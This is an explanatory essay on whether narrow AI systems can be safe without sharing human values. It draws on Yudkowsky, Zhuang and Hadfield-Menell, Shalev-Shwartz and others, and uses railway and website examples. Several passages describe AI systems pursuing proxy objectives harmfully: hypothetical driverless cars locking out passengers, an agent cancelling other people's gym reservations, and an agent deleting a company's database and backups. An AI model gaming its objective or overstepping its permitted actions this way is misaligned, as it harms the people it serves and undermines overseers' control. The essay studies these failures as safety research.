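# Can a narrow AI be made safe without sharing human values?

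## What "narrow", "safe" and "sharing values" mean

A narrow AI system does one kind of work, such as reading mammograms, flagging stolen credit cards or setting railway switches, and is useless for anything else. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns broader systems that can act on almost any part of the world. Its most common proposed remedy is value alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. This remedy fits narrow systems badly, because a program that models only switches and trains cannot represent friendship, fairness or grief. Engineers can instead choose the system's goal carefully, forbid certain actions or limit what the system is able to do. Whether these measures are enough depends a good deal on what "narrow", "safe" and "share" mean, and people who write about AI use all three words loosely.

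### Narrow

A system can be narrow in its task, its model of the world, or its actions. Its task is the job its designers built it to do. Its model is the set of distinctions it can draw. A chess program, for example, can distinguish one arrangement of pieces from another but not a child's game from a title match. A system's range of action is everything its outputs can change.

These limits usually occur together, but a system can have some without the others. A large language model that a company uses only to sort its post into five trays has a narrow task and narrow actions, but a very broad model of the world. A controller that reads only the frequency of an electricity grid and can cut the power to a city has a tiny model of the world but very wide actions. A fully narrow system has all of these limits, though it may still be highly capable or dangerous within them.

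*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) measures narrowness differently, by how much human help a system needs whenever its setting changes. A system that needs a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. By that measure most large language models are narrow, because somebody has to re-prompt or retrain them for each new context. The measure is reasonable for judging how well a system adapts, but much less useful for judging safety, because a model that needs a person to re-prompt it can still represent and produce nearly anything that can be put into words.

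A system that is narrow by construction also differs from a general model that somebody has given one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how developers build each one. For a task-specific system, they start with the task, collect inputs paired with the right answers, and train on those. They usually have to start again for a new task. They train a general-purpose model with no particular task in view, and Wang and colleagues still consider it general-purpose even after someone fine-tunes it to make a single kind of prediction. The European Union's AI Act similarly counts a model as general-purpose if it can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the supplier markets it.

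Whether a system is narrow matters mostly for testing. With a task-specific system, evaluators know which inputs can arrive and what a right answer looks like, and a second team can repeat the test and expect the same result. Wang and colleagues argue that none of this holds for general-purpose models. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for language models that are specialised by design, defines them partly by "intentional domain restriction" and "bounded competence", and claims they are safer only for work where people can clearly specify the domain's boundaries. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that a network's skills often do not sit in separate, removable parts, which makes it harder to cut a narrow model out of a general one.

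### Three relations to human values

Many lifts have a beam of light across the doorway, and the doors reopen when something breaks it. Engineers designed this system to protect people, and it does so reliably, but nothing in the lift represents a person, and a suitcase also makes the doors reopen. Values of this kind are embedded, meaning that designers have put them into a system's rules and limits but the system does not represent them.

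Suppose a model is trained on thousands of people's judgments about everyday conduct. Given a story about someone who reads a friend's diary, it predicts that most people would call this wrong. The model has represented values, meaning values it can predict or describe. These predictions need not affect what the model does, let alone how its owner uses it. A swindler, for example, could use the same predictions to choose the most effective lie.

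A system shares human values when they guide its own choices as they guide ours. For example, a conscientious nurse who reads a prescription for ten times the usual dose rings the doctor before giving it, even if no rule covers the case, because she does not want the patient to come to harm. The same concern would guide her in a car park, or in an emergency that no hospital has planned for.

In 2006, the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor proposed a well-known scale of ethical agents, which he later explained for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Ethical impact agents, the lowest level, have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them, as when a digital watch gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that dispenses the right sum and caps daily withdrawals, or a cockpit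 alarm that warns a pilot of approaching ground. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can do that too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Embedded values closely match Moor's implicit agents, but the rest of his scale matches less well. The model that predicts verdicts represents values, but it is not an explicit ethical agent, because Moor reserves that term for agents that act from ethics, and a predictor may not act on its predictions at all. Sharing values also does not require everything that a full ethical agent has. If our values guided a machine's choices as they guide the nurse's, the machine would share them in the sense that bears on safety, whether or not it was conscious. Moor himself notes that a chess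 computer plays well without consciousness, and he sees no reason why adequate information, processed acceptably, would not be enough for ethics too.

The boundaries between these kinds of agent are also not sharp, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, calls the step from impact agents to implicit ones relatively small, the step to explicit agents much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents "a huge gulf". Safety is within the reach of ordinary engineering if it needs only embedded values, but nobody yet knows how to supply shared values with confidence.

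Moor thought that to aim only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little". But he was considering robots of growing autonomy, and he conceded that a robot without common sense might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. A narrow system operates only in such a set, so we can't conclude much about narrow systems from his view.

### Safe

Safety engineers mean something more modest by "safe" than most people do. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Every product has hazards on this account. The guide discourages using "safety" as an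 adjective and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Human values enter this definition through tolerable risk, the level of risk that people accept in a given context, which ISO/IEC tie to "the current values of society". People apply those values when they decide that one derailment in so many million journeys is acceptable, but the brakes don't need to represent any part of that decision. The guide also requires designers to allow for misuse that the supplier never intended but that predictable human behaviour will produce. Its order of remedies is a design that removes the hazard, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for the user, since guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

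A claim that a system is safe holds only for particular places and uses. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows the term "operational design domain" from driverless cars to describe the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Moor gives an example of a system that left its domain just by continuing to run. A program that stored years as two digits did no harm until the end of 1999, then began to treat 2000 as earlier than 1999. So "safe" means "posing a tolerably low risk of harm under stated operating conditions", where the conditions are the places, inputs, users and uses for which someone has argued that the risk is tolerably low.

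A system can therefore do exactly what its makers asked and still be unsafe. Khlaaf compares two requirements for a driverless car. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a cyclist to reach its lane still meets the first requirement. Engineers derive the second by asking what harm the car could do both when it meets its specification and when it fails to.

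Khlaaf complains that AI researchers have lost this distinction. Value alignment, as she reads it, is one more system requirement, because it describes what the people behind the system want from it. Treating a system as safe because it meets that intent skips the search for hazards, and she thinks this has let companies "abdicate safety". She argues that somebody has to look for hazards however good the intent, because well-meant specifications still produce harm that nobody explored, in AI as in other safety-critical systems. This is her answer to the obvious objection that people don't want to be hurt, so a properly aligned system would already count harm against an action.

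Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeat the charge in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They also read 94 much-cited alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. That count is good evidence that the field is vague about what "values" means. It does not measure how often researchers confuse alignment with safety, and the evidence for that is still Khlaaf's reading of the literature. The charge also applies less to some recent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) organises part of safety research around designing systems that meet a specification and verifying that they do, but it also lists methods for finding loopholes in the specification.

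Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside it, and that a misaligned system may cause none. The nurse, for example, has good values but can still inject the wrong drug from a mislabelled ampoule, while a chess program that pursues only checkmate hurts nobody. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, but he grants that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

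### A railway with four states

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from a small example. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) illustrate a theorem about small errors in what a system values with an imagined AI system that runs a railway junction. Two trains approach in the same direction, and the system controls a switch for each, which either lets the train go straight or makes it turn. Cross and colleagues rate how much people value each of the four possible outcomes, from 0 for the worst outcome imaginable to 1 for the best.

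| State | Train 1 | Train 2 | Result | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | straight | straight | no delay | 0.9 |
| ab | straight | turns | delay | 0.7 |
| ba | turns | straight | delay | 0.4 |
| bb | turns | turns | crash | 0.0 |

A state is one way the world can be, in as much detail as the model allows. This model is very simple and leaves out weather and passengers. The objective is the quantity that designers build or train the system to increase. It might be the last column of the table, but more often it is a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want and differs from it in at least one state. Suppose the railway company scores the system by how few minutes of lateness the next station records. That works tolerably in aa, ab and ba. In bb the trains crash and neither reaches the next station, so the station records no lateness and bb scores as well as a perfect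 run.

How much the flaw matters depends on optimising power, which is how strongly the system shifts probability towards states that score high on its objective. Cross and colleagues write it as a number k and give a standard formula for one kind of optimiser. If p(x) is the probability of state x before the system does anything, and g(x) is the state's score, the probability afterwards is

p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) ÷ the sum of p(y) · e^(k·g(y)) over all states y.

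At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, the best-scoring states become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the four states start out equally likely and the objective is the true human values. The chance of a crash is then 25% at k = 0, about 14% at k = 1 and about 0.01% at k = 10, where the probability of aa is nearly 88%. If the objective is recorded lateness instead, aa and bb tie for the best score, and the chance of a crash rises from 25% towards 50% as k grows.

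Now suppose that engineers copy the right-hand column into the controller without error. It will pick aa, as we would, and within these four states its choices will match those of a careful signaller. The controller still doesn't share our values, because only the engineers understand that 0.0 stands for death and injury. If a track worker is on the straight line, the controller has no state that represents her, so it sends both trains straight on. A human signaller who saw her would stop them. The railway company could also have protected her without changing the controller, by using a locked gate or a rule about working hours to keep her off the line while trains were running.

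Must a system have human values embedded in it, represent them, or share them in order to pose a tolerably low risk of harm under its stated operating conditions? Systems differ widely in their tasks, models and capabilities, so the question must also specify which systems it covers.

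## The argument that no partial set of values is safe

The best-known argument that an AI must share human values to be safe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The essay divides genies into three groups: those you can safely tell to do whatever you should wish for, those that are dangerous whatever you wish for, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". Yudkowsky says almost nothing more about the third group. Most narrow systems seem to belong in it, so whether his argument applies to narrow AI depends largely on how powerful or intelligent a system must be to leave that group.

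### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous genie is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Users can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will end up tails 99 times out of 100.

Suppose outcome x has probability p(x) without the pump and reset probability r(x). With the pump, its probability is

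p(x) · (1 − r(x)) ÷ the sum of p(y) · (1 − r(y)) over all outcomes y.

This is the railway junction formula with 1 − r(x) in place of e^(k·g(x)), so the pump is an optimiser. The more sharply the user varies 1 − r(x) between outcomes, the more optimising power the pump has.

Now suppose a fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The pump doesn't understand English, so you show its scanner a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air, which moves her away from the centre as you specified. The pump also has a Regret Button, and any future in which you press it is almost certain to reset. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes you, because a future in which you die before pressing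 it is much less likely to reset.

You could try again and rule out futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely. This time your mother falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. You could rule that out too, but Yudkowsky thinks you would never finish. You want your mother alive, unburnt, not traumatised, and in touch with the people she knows. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it. You would also have to decide whether to accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a safe genie has to share all the criteria you use to judge outcomes.

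The argument has four premises:

1. Any short request omits things that we care about.
2. A strong search reaches outcomes that nobody pictured.
3. Patches cannot list every bad outcome.
4. Only the full set of our judgement criteria excludes all the bad outcomes.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had expected advanced AI to struggle to understand human values. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, which is roughly the length of the shortest message that could describe all our judgements. He thinks this message is finite but long, and that its length matters for the goals builders must give a superintelligence, not for what it can understand or predict. So a system that predicted our judgements perfectly would still not meet premise 4 unless it also acted on them.

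### What a request leaves out

The wish in the burning building specified only distance, which is a small part of what anyone wants for their mother. In a passage quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why such omissions do harm. If a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and we may care about one of those. The objective gives the others no weight, so even a tiny gain in score justifies setting them to any value.

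Leaving a variable out of the objective does harm only if the system can change that variable. A chess program's objective leaves out almost everything people care about, but no legal move can injure anyone. It leaves out nothing about winning at chess, since the complete test for checkmate fits on a page. The junction is a harder case, because its trains can hit the track worker whom the controller's model leaves out. Premise 1 is therefore a problem for a narrow system when its actions affect more than its objective covers.

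### How strong a search has to be

Premise 2 does not apply to weak genies, so the argument does not cover them. A program that compares three routes out of a building and picks the shortest will never find a plan that involves the gas main. This leaves open how much optimising power a system would need, within a small domain, before the premise applied to it.

The junction formula gives a rough answer. Suppose that one disastrous outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of happening without the system, and that it scores d higher on the objective than all the other outcomes, which tie. The disaster becomes more likely than not once k exceeds about 13.8 ÷ d, where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. If the disaster were a thousand times rarer, this threshold would rise by only half, to about 20.7 ÷ d. A disaster's rarity is therefore poor protection against a system that optimises hard.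 It is much safer to make the disaster impossible, because an outcome that starts with a probability of zero keeps it at any value of k.

Premise 2 also requires that nobody pictured the outcome. The crash is one of only four states, so the controller that minimises recorded lateness hardly needs to search to reach it, and any engineer who reads the table can see the problem. A junction with 40 two-way switches has about 1.1 trillion settings. A computer that tries a million settings a second can try them all in under two weeks, but no team of engineers could read the list in a lifetime. So the premise can apply to a system with a single kind of task if the system searches more possibilities than its designers can check one by one or cover with a general rule.

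Such a search may need no intelligence. Yudkowsky recalls that some early biologists expected natural selection for small groups to produce animals that held back from breeding. When researchers enforced that kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved to be cannibals, eating immature females in particular. Cannibals left more offspring than animals that held back, but the biologists had thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves.

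In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) imagine driverless cars that keep learning on public roads. The designers penalise accidents, driving below the legal speed, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but forget to reward the cars for carrying people. They release millions of these cars. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive along the motorway at exactly the legal speed, with no accidents, almost no jerk, and nobody inside to disrupt the ride.

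This story is hypothetical, and it assumes the cars can learn that passengers get out of a car that stops for no reason. Learning that takes a wider model of the world than steering does, but the cars still don't need to be able to do anything except drive.

Yudkowsky's phrase "powerful or intelligent" thus groups together properties that a system can have separately. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that excellent performance at one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. It also argues that odd errors do not on their own show a lack of general intelligence. A system may therefore be a strong genie within its own task and a weak one elsewhere, and the exemption for weak genies does not cover harms that it can cause through that task.

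### Whether only a whole morality will do

Yudkowsky compares patching a wish to teaching a machine arithmetic one sum at a time, starting with fifteen plus fifteen is thirty. The list of sums would never end, but a short rule for addition covers them all. Premise 3 is therefore strongest where nobody knows a short rule. The attempt to write one for the burning building, by forbidding its materials to scatter, did not address the window. On a railway, a rule that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track would prevent every collision between trains, however many switches there were, but it would not protect the track worker.

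Premise 4 doesn't follow from the other three. A rule can exclude every intolerable outcome without ranking the rest as we would, if we accept that it will also exclude some good ones. For example, lift doors reopen for a suitcase as well as for a person, and engineers accept the delay because a lift that could recognise people would cost more to build.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also uses "safe" in a more demanding sense than engineers do. He calls a genie safe if it brings about what you really wanted. Many of his examples therefore concern better and worse outcomes, such as whether a firefighter leads your mother out or a giant purple monster seizes her and frightens her badly. A rescue service that sometimes frightened people could still pose a tolerably low risk of harm. One reader who commented on the essay argued that a genie might struggle to tell whether you would prefer a 200-year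 life with a 20% chance of a painful death or a 201-year life with a 21% chance, but that you lose little if it gets such a close choice wrong.

The conclusion is still plausible for the Outcome Pump, because the pump can bring about almost anything physics allows and nobody has a cautious rule that covers all of that. Yudkowsky says it is especially hard to know which values you will need when a wish is longer-term or wider-range than a rescue. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference article on AI systems that carry out limited tasks, likewise suggests that describing how to do one task safely "might be simpler" than describing everything of value, though still difficult. A request to set two switches for the next ten minutes is far smaller than either author's examples.

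### Narrow machines as counterexamples

Alexander Kruel, a critic of MIRI's arguments, challenged defenders of those arguments with a table comparing narrow and general AI. The column on general AI is a caricature of what he took them to believe, and he asked them which entries they disputed.

| Question | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can it in principle behave as people intend? | Yes, well enough | Yes, well enough |
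| When does it fail to? | When it is broken, for example because it mismanages memory | Whenever nobody has proved that it has a perfect encoding of human values, or a safe way to get one, and the task of protecting them |
| What happens when it fails? | It crashes, freezes or halts | It works superhumanly well, but destroys everything of value |
| What if its resources, space or time are limited? | It works within the limits | It always removes or bypasses the limits |

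Kruel complains that nobody has explained why software should change so completely when it becomes general. One explanation, from *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, is that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that a system without it lacks "truly transformative capabilities". If that is right, there is a sharp divide between narrow and general systems, and a narrow system remains less dangerous however good it becomes at its task, though it could still crash a train.

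The claim that narrow systems stop working when they fail is also doubtful. The lateness controller can make two trains collide while every component works correctly. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that traditional software usually fails by freezing, crashing or getting stuck, while AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to act. One agent they describe got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Another hit a snag during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Agents like these usually have broad models of the world and access to real accounts, so they are not fully narrow, but booking a gym class is a very narrow task.

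Kruel also argues from error prevention, one of the abilities people intend their systems to have. He claims that a system no better than humans at preventing errors poses no existential risk. To build a better one, he argues, people would first have to become much better at preventing errors themselves, and then they wouldn't make the error that leads to catastrophe. But he treats error prevention as a single skill. Engineers might become very good at proving that a program meets its specification and still leave the passengers out of that specification.

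Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, also appealed to narrow machines, in a Facebook post that he marked as not really serious. He wrote that people already build machines with superhuman intelligence in very narrow domains, including a $30 toy that will beat you at chess. If somebody built a malevolent general AI, he argued, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He thought the narrow AI would win because it could devote all its computing power to that goal.

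Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, had restated Yudkowsky's conclusion in *value is complex and fragile* (2012). In his reply to LeCun, he agreed that any danger was probably decades away, but said the worry was that a capable system would do harm incidentally while pursuing another goal. He knew of nobody who worried about malevolence. He quoted Russell's passage to explain how incidental harm could happen, and ignored the proposal for a narrow AI because he took it to be the joke.

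The chess toy is a good counterexample to the idea that superhuman search is dangerous in itself, but the AI that hunts other AIs is a much weaker one. It has a single purpose, but it would have to act on any computer where its enemy might be running, including those in hospitals and power stations. An order to destroy the enemy leaves these out, just as the wish for distance from the building left out the mother's health.

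### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend most existing machine learning more carefully, by distinguishing two kinds of misalignment. In strategic misalignment, a system changes the world while optimising its reward, like the cars that got rid of their passengers. In agnostic misalignment, the system does not change the world while it learns, and harm comes only when people later use the result. Their example is Netflix's recommendation system, which learned what viewers liked and was followed by binge viewing. They compare this to cows that produce methane and engines that contribute to climate change.

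Their definitions begin with a verifier, a function that returns 1 if a sequence of world states accords with human interests and 0 if it doesn't. A probability distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if the verifier returns 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. As they read the literature, an objective counts as aligned only if every policy that maximises it leads to a 0-aligned distribution. They find this definition useless because a fleet of faultless driverless cars would fail the test if it put drivers out of work and unrest followed.

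They therefore introduce a buffered environment, a simulator with the same observations and actions as the real world but a different set of states. A learner is δ-non-strategic if the policy it learns in such an environment is δ-aligned there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove that ordinary learning from data is non-strategic. Suppose a program learns to read mammograms from a fixed collection of images, each paired with the correct diagnosis. What the program learns affects its answers but not which image comes next. The verifier receives the images and correct diagnoses but not the program's answers, so it can't distinguish one version of the program from another. If the collection was acceptable at the start, it remains acceptable.

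Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call non-strategic learners "safe", but their proof, though valid, establishes much less. It rules out only a learner that rearranges the world during training to improve its score, so a program that calls every tumour harmless can count as safe just as easily as an accurate one. They accept that a non-strategic learner may still cause harm once people deploy it, but they attribute this to butterfly effects or malicious use, neither of which they consider an AI problem. A program that misses a patient's tumour causes harm without either. The theorem also assumes that the learner doesn't influence its data, which is false of a recommendation system that keeps learning from what people watched on its advice.

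Their other theorem covers systems that learn by trial and error in a simulator. It assumes that a person who watches a simulated run can tell whether it accords with human interests. People watch m random runs, where m is at least log(1/ν) ÷ δ, and approve the policy only if every run is acceptable. A policy that goes wrong in more than a fraction δ of runs then passes with probability at most ν, because the probability that all m runs look acceptable is at most (1 − δ)^m ≤ e^(−δm) ≤ ν.

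If the policy fails in one run in a thousand, they would have to watch 4,606 runs to reduce the chance of wrongly passing it to 1%. If it fails in one run in a million, they would have to watch about 4.6 million, which at a minute each would take nearly nine years without a break. Common failures are much easier to catch. Under strong optimisation, the lateness controller crashes the trains about half the time, so ten runs would expose it with a probability of 99.9%.

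This answers premises 3 and 4 better than Kruel or LeCun did. The people who watch the runs can apply their whole morality to what they see, without writing it down or getting the machine to share it. They only need to recognise a bad outcome when the system produces one, whereas the user of the Outcome Pump has to foresee it, because the pump has no simulator and the user first learns of its plan when the building explodes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise regard trial-and-error learning in the real world as categorically unsafe, since even the test runs could hurt people.

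The method still depends on what the simulator shows. People would approve a junction controller that runs over the track worker if the simulation left the worker out. They might also miss a simulated harm that was hard to see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns to make people happy by gradually making them less intelligent, which could take a generation to notice. They call this "the matrix problem", after the film. They leave open when people can be trusted to spot such harms, but suspect that this trust can probably be justified only in narrowly defined applications.

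## Writing the objective carefully

Any objective that engineers write for a narrow system will leave out most of what people value. This does no harm in chess because chess is a closed domain, where written rules define success and the system's actions affect little else that matters.

Driving is an open domain. A designer might reward a car for short journeys and smooth braking and penalise collisions, and the car could still hold up an ambulance or take a short cut past a school as children are leaving. The designer can add ambulances and schools to the objective, but has no rule book for checking whether the list is complete. Ranking posts on a social network is even more open. The system only puts posts in order, but that order affects what people believe, how they treat one another and what they write next.

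*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares written objectives with contracts, which are usually incomplete, perhaps unavoidably. For example, a contract with a removal firm doesn't forbid the crew to drive across the neighbour's lawn, but the crew keeps off it because law and custom fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by reading the contract in its legal and social context. A narrow system can't do that, so its designers need to know which gaps are harmless.

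### When an omission ruins the outcome

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is the best-known mathematical treatment of this question. In its model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and human utility U(s) rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the system an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the system maximizes that objective.

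Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends up at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective does mention. That would increase the system's score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers write an objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

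Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, that diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and that nothing can fall below 0. If the system treats the members of each pair alike, it takes the site through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue, engagement quality (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Score on the objective | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
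| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility reaches 20, its maximum, and then drops well below where it started. The score improves steadily throughout, so anyone watching only the score would miss the drop.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Utility then eventually falls below u, whichever attributes the designers mentioned and whatever algorithm the system uses. Diminishing returns are one common reason the first condition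 holds. Each extra unit of revenue, for example, adds less to utility, relative to its cost, than the unit before.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but thinks the second misses what goes wrong, for two reasons. First, the second theorem shows that optimisation would ruin things if some floor were low enough, but a real floor may be high. If all four attributes of the website had started at 2, utility would have risen from 8 to 14.1, and the crude objective would have helped people a good deal. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, yet an objective can do great harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

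Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every state that is best for people has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. Maximising the written objective then never gives people the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the objective then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had switched the system on. The website that starts at 3 and 6 meets this condition because its utility cannot exceed 17.3 without any diversity, but the website that starts at 2 does not. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a precise measure of utility.

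The objection about floors matters most for narrow systems. A floor in this model is the worst that can happen to something the objective leaves out. A program that only sorts a company's post into five trays can do so little that the floors are high. The worst it can do to most of what people value is delay a letter.

The chess program falls outside the first theorem for a different reason. The theorem's proof assumes that the system can lower an attribute its objective doesn't mention and use the freed resources to improve its score. A chess program can't get a better position by making anyone lonelier. It might play better with more electricity, and if it could obtain more by itself, the proof would begin to apply. A ranking system competes for its users' limited attention from the start, so it can nearly always trade something people value for clicks.

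### Correcting the objective as the system runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies and a combination of both. The first is to make the system hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in its score is then a gain for people, provided that the objective values the mentioned attributes as people do. On the website, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and utility would rise from 18 to 19.5 and stop. A closed domain provides this protection automatically. In an open domain, the system would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

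Their second remedy is to let people replace the objective, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This does not help if the system may be wasteful, because in the worst case such a system destroys a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only as much as it must to raise its score.

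People then choose which attributes the objective mentions by their sensitivity, which is how much utility changes when an attribute changes, divided by how much cost changes. If the objective mentions the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the score also make people better off. On the website, revenue and engagement quality are the most sensitive at first because the website has the least of them. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and people should stop the system. In this example that is also the best state, but in general the method guarantees only improvement. To guarantee that the system approaches the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the remedies. The objective mentions the most and least sensitive attributes, people keep updating it, and the other attributes stay fixed.

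Neth objects that people who could do all this would hardly need a simplified objective. They would have to measure every attribute, including the ones they left out because nobody could measure them, and know how much each contributes to utility. He prefers the more modest rule of optimising the best objective you can write and stopping when things get worse. People then need to know only whether their situation is getting better or worse, though he admits that this can also be hard, because harm may be delayed or have a cause other than the system. The system must also let people switch it off.

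This rule suits some narrow systems very well. If a sorting program starts putting invoices in the wrong tray, the accounts department will notice within hours, and the program can't stop anyone from switching it off. The rule suits the ranking system badly, because a community can decline slowly and for many reasons, which makes the system's part hard to spot. It also suits a railway controller badly. A crash is obvious, but switching the controller off afterwards can't undo the harm to the passengers.

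### One wrong score

The website's objective had a large gap. Cross and colleagues, who devised the railway junction, ask how small an error in an objective can be and still lead to disaster. They write f for human values and g for the values the system acts on. An optimiser, as they define it, takes a target g, a starting distribution p and an optimising power k, and returns a new probability distribution over states. It must satisfy these conditions:

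- At k = 0 the distribution stays as it was.
- The expected score on g never falls as k grows.
- As k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states that score close to the maximum, and the expected score approaches that maximum.

The exponential formula used for the junction earlier is one example, which Cross and colleagues call a Boltzmann optimiser.

The function g is called η-catastrophic for f if the expected human value ends up at η or below as k grows without limit, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each state some chance. η must be lower than the best value available. If η is the lowest value of any state, g is called catastrophic.

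Now suppose that the designers test an objective before they use it, and accept it if it disagrees with human values on no more than a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers a finite set of states X, scored from 0 to 1, where people do not value all states equally and consider none perfect. A catastrophic objective can pass the test if and only if

β ≥ 1 ÷ |X|,

where |X| is the number of states. To construct one, copy the human values exactly and then change the score of the worst state to 1. A stricter test would allow no disagreement at all, since one state is the smallest possible error.

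At the junction, 1 ÷ |X| is a quarter. Let the system's objective score the crash 1.0 and agree with people about the other three states. From equal odds, a Boltzmann optimiser gives these results:

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash, wrong objective | Expected human value, wrong objective | Expected human value, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
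| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| no limit | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

At k = 1, the false score lowers people's expected value by 0.12 compared with the true scores. At k = 10, the loss is 0.61, even though the objective is still correct for three out of four states.

Checking scores at random is a poor way to find such an error. If one of the 1.1 trillion settings of a 40-switch junction has the wrong score, a million random checks have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Watching simulated runs works much better, as it did for the lateness controller, because the optimiser selects the wrongly scored setting.

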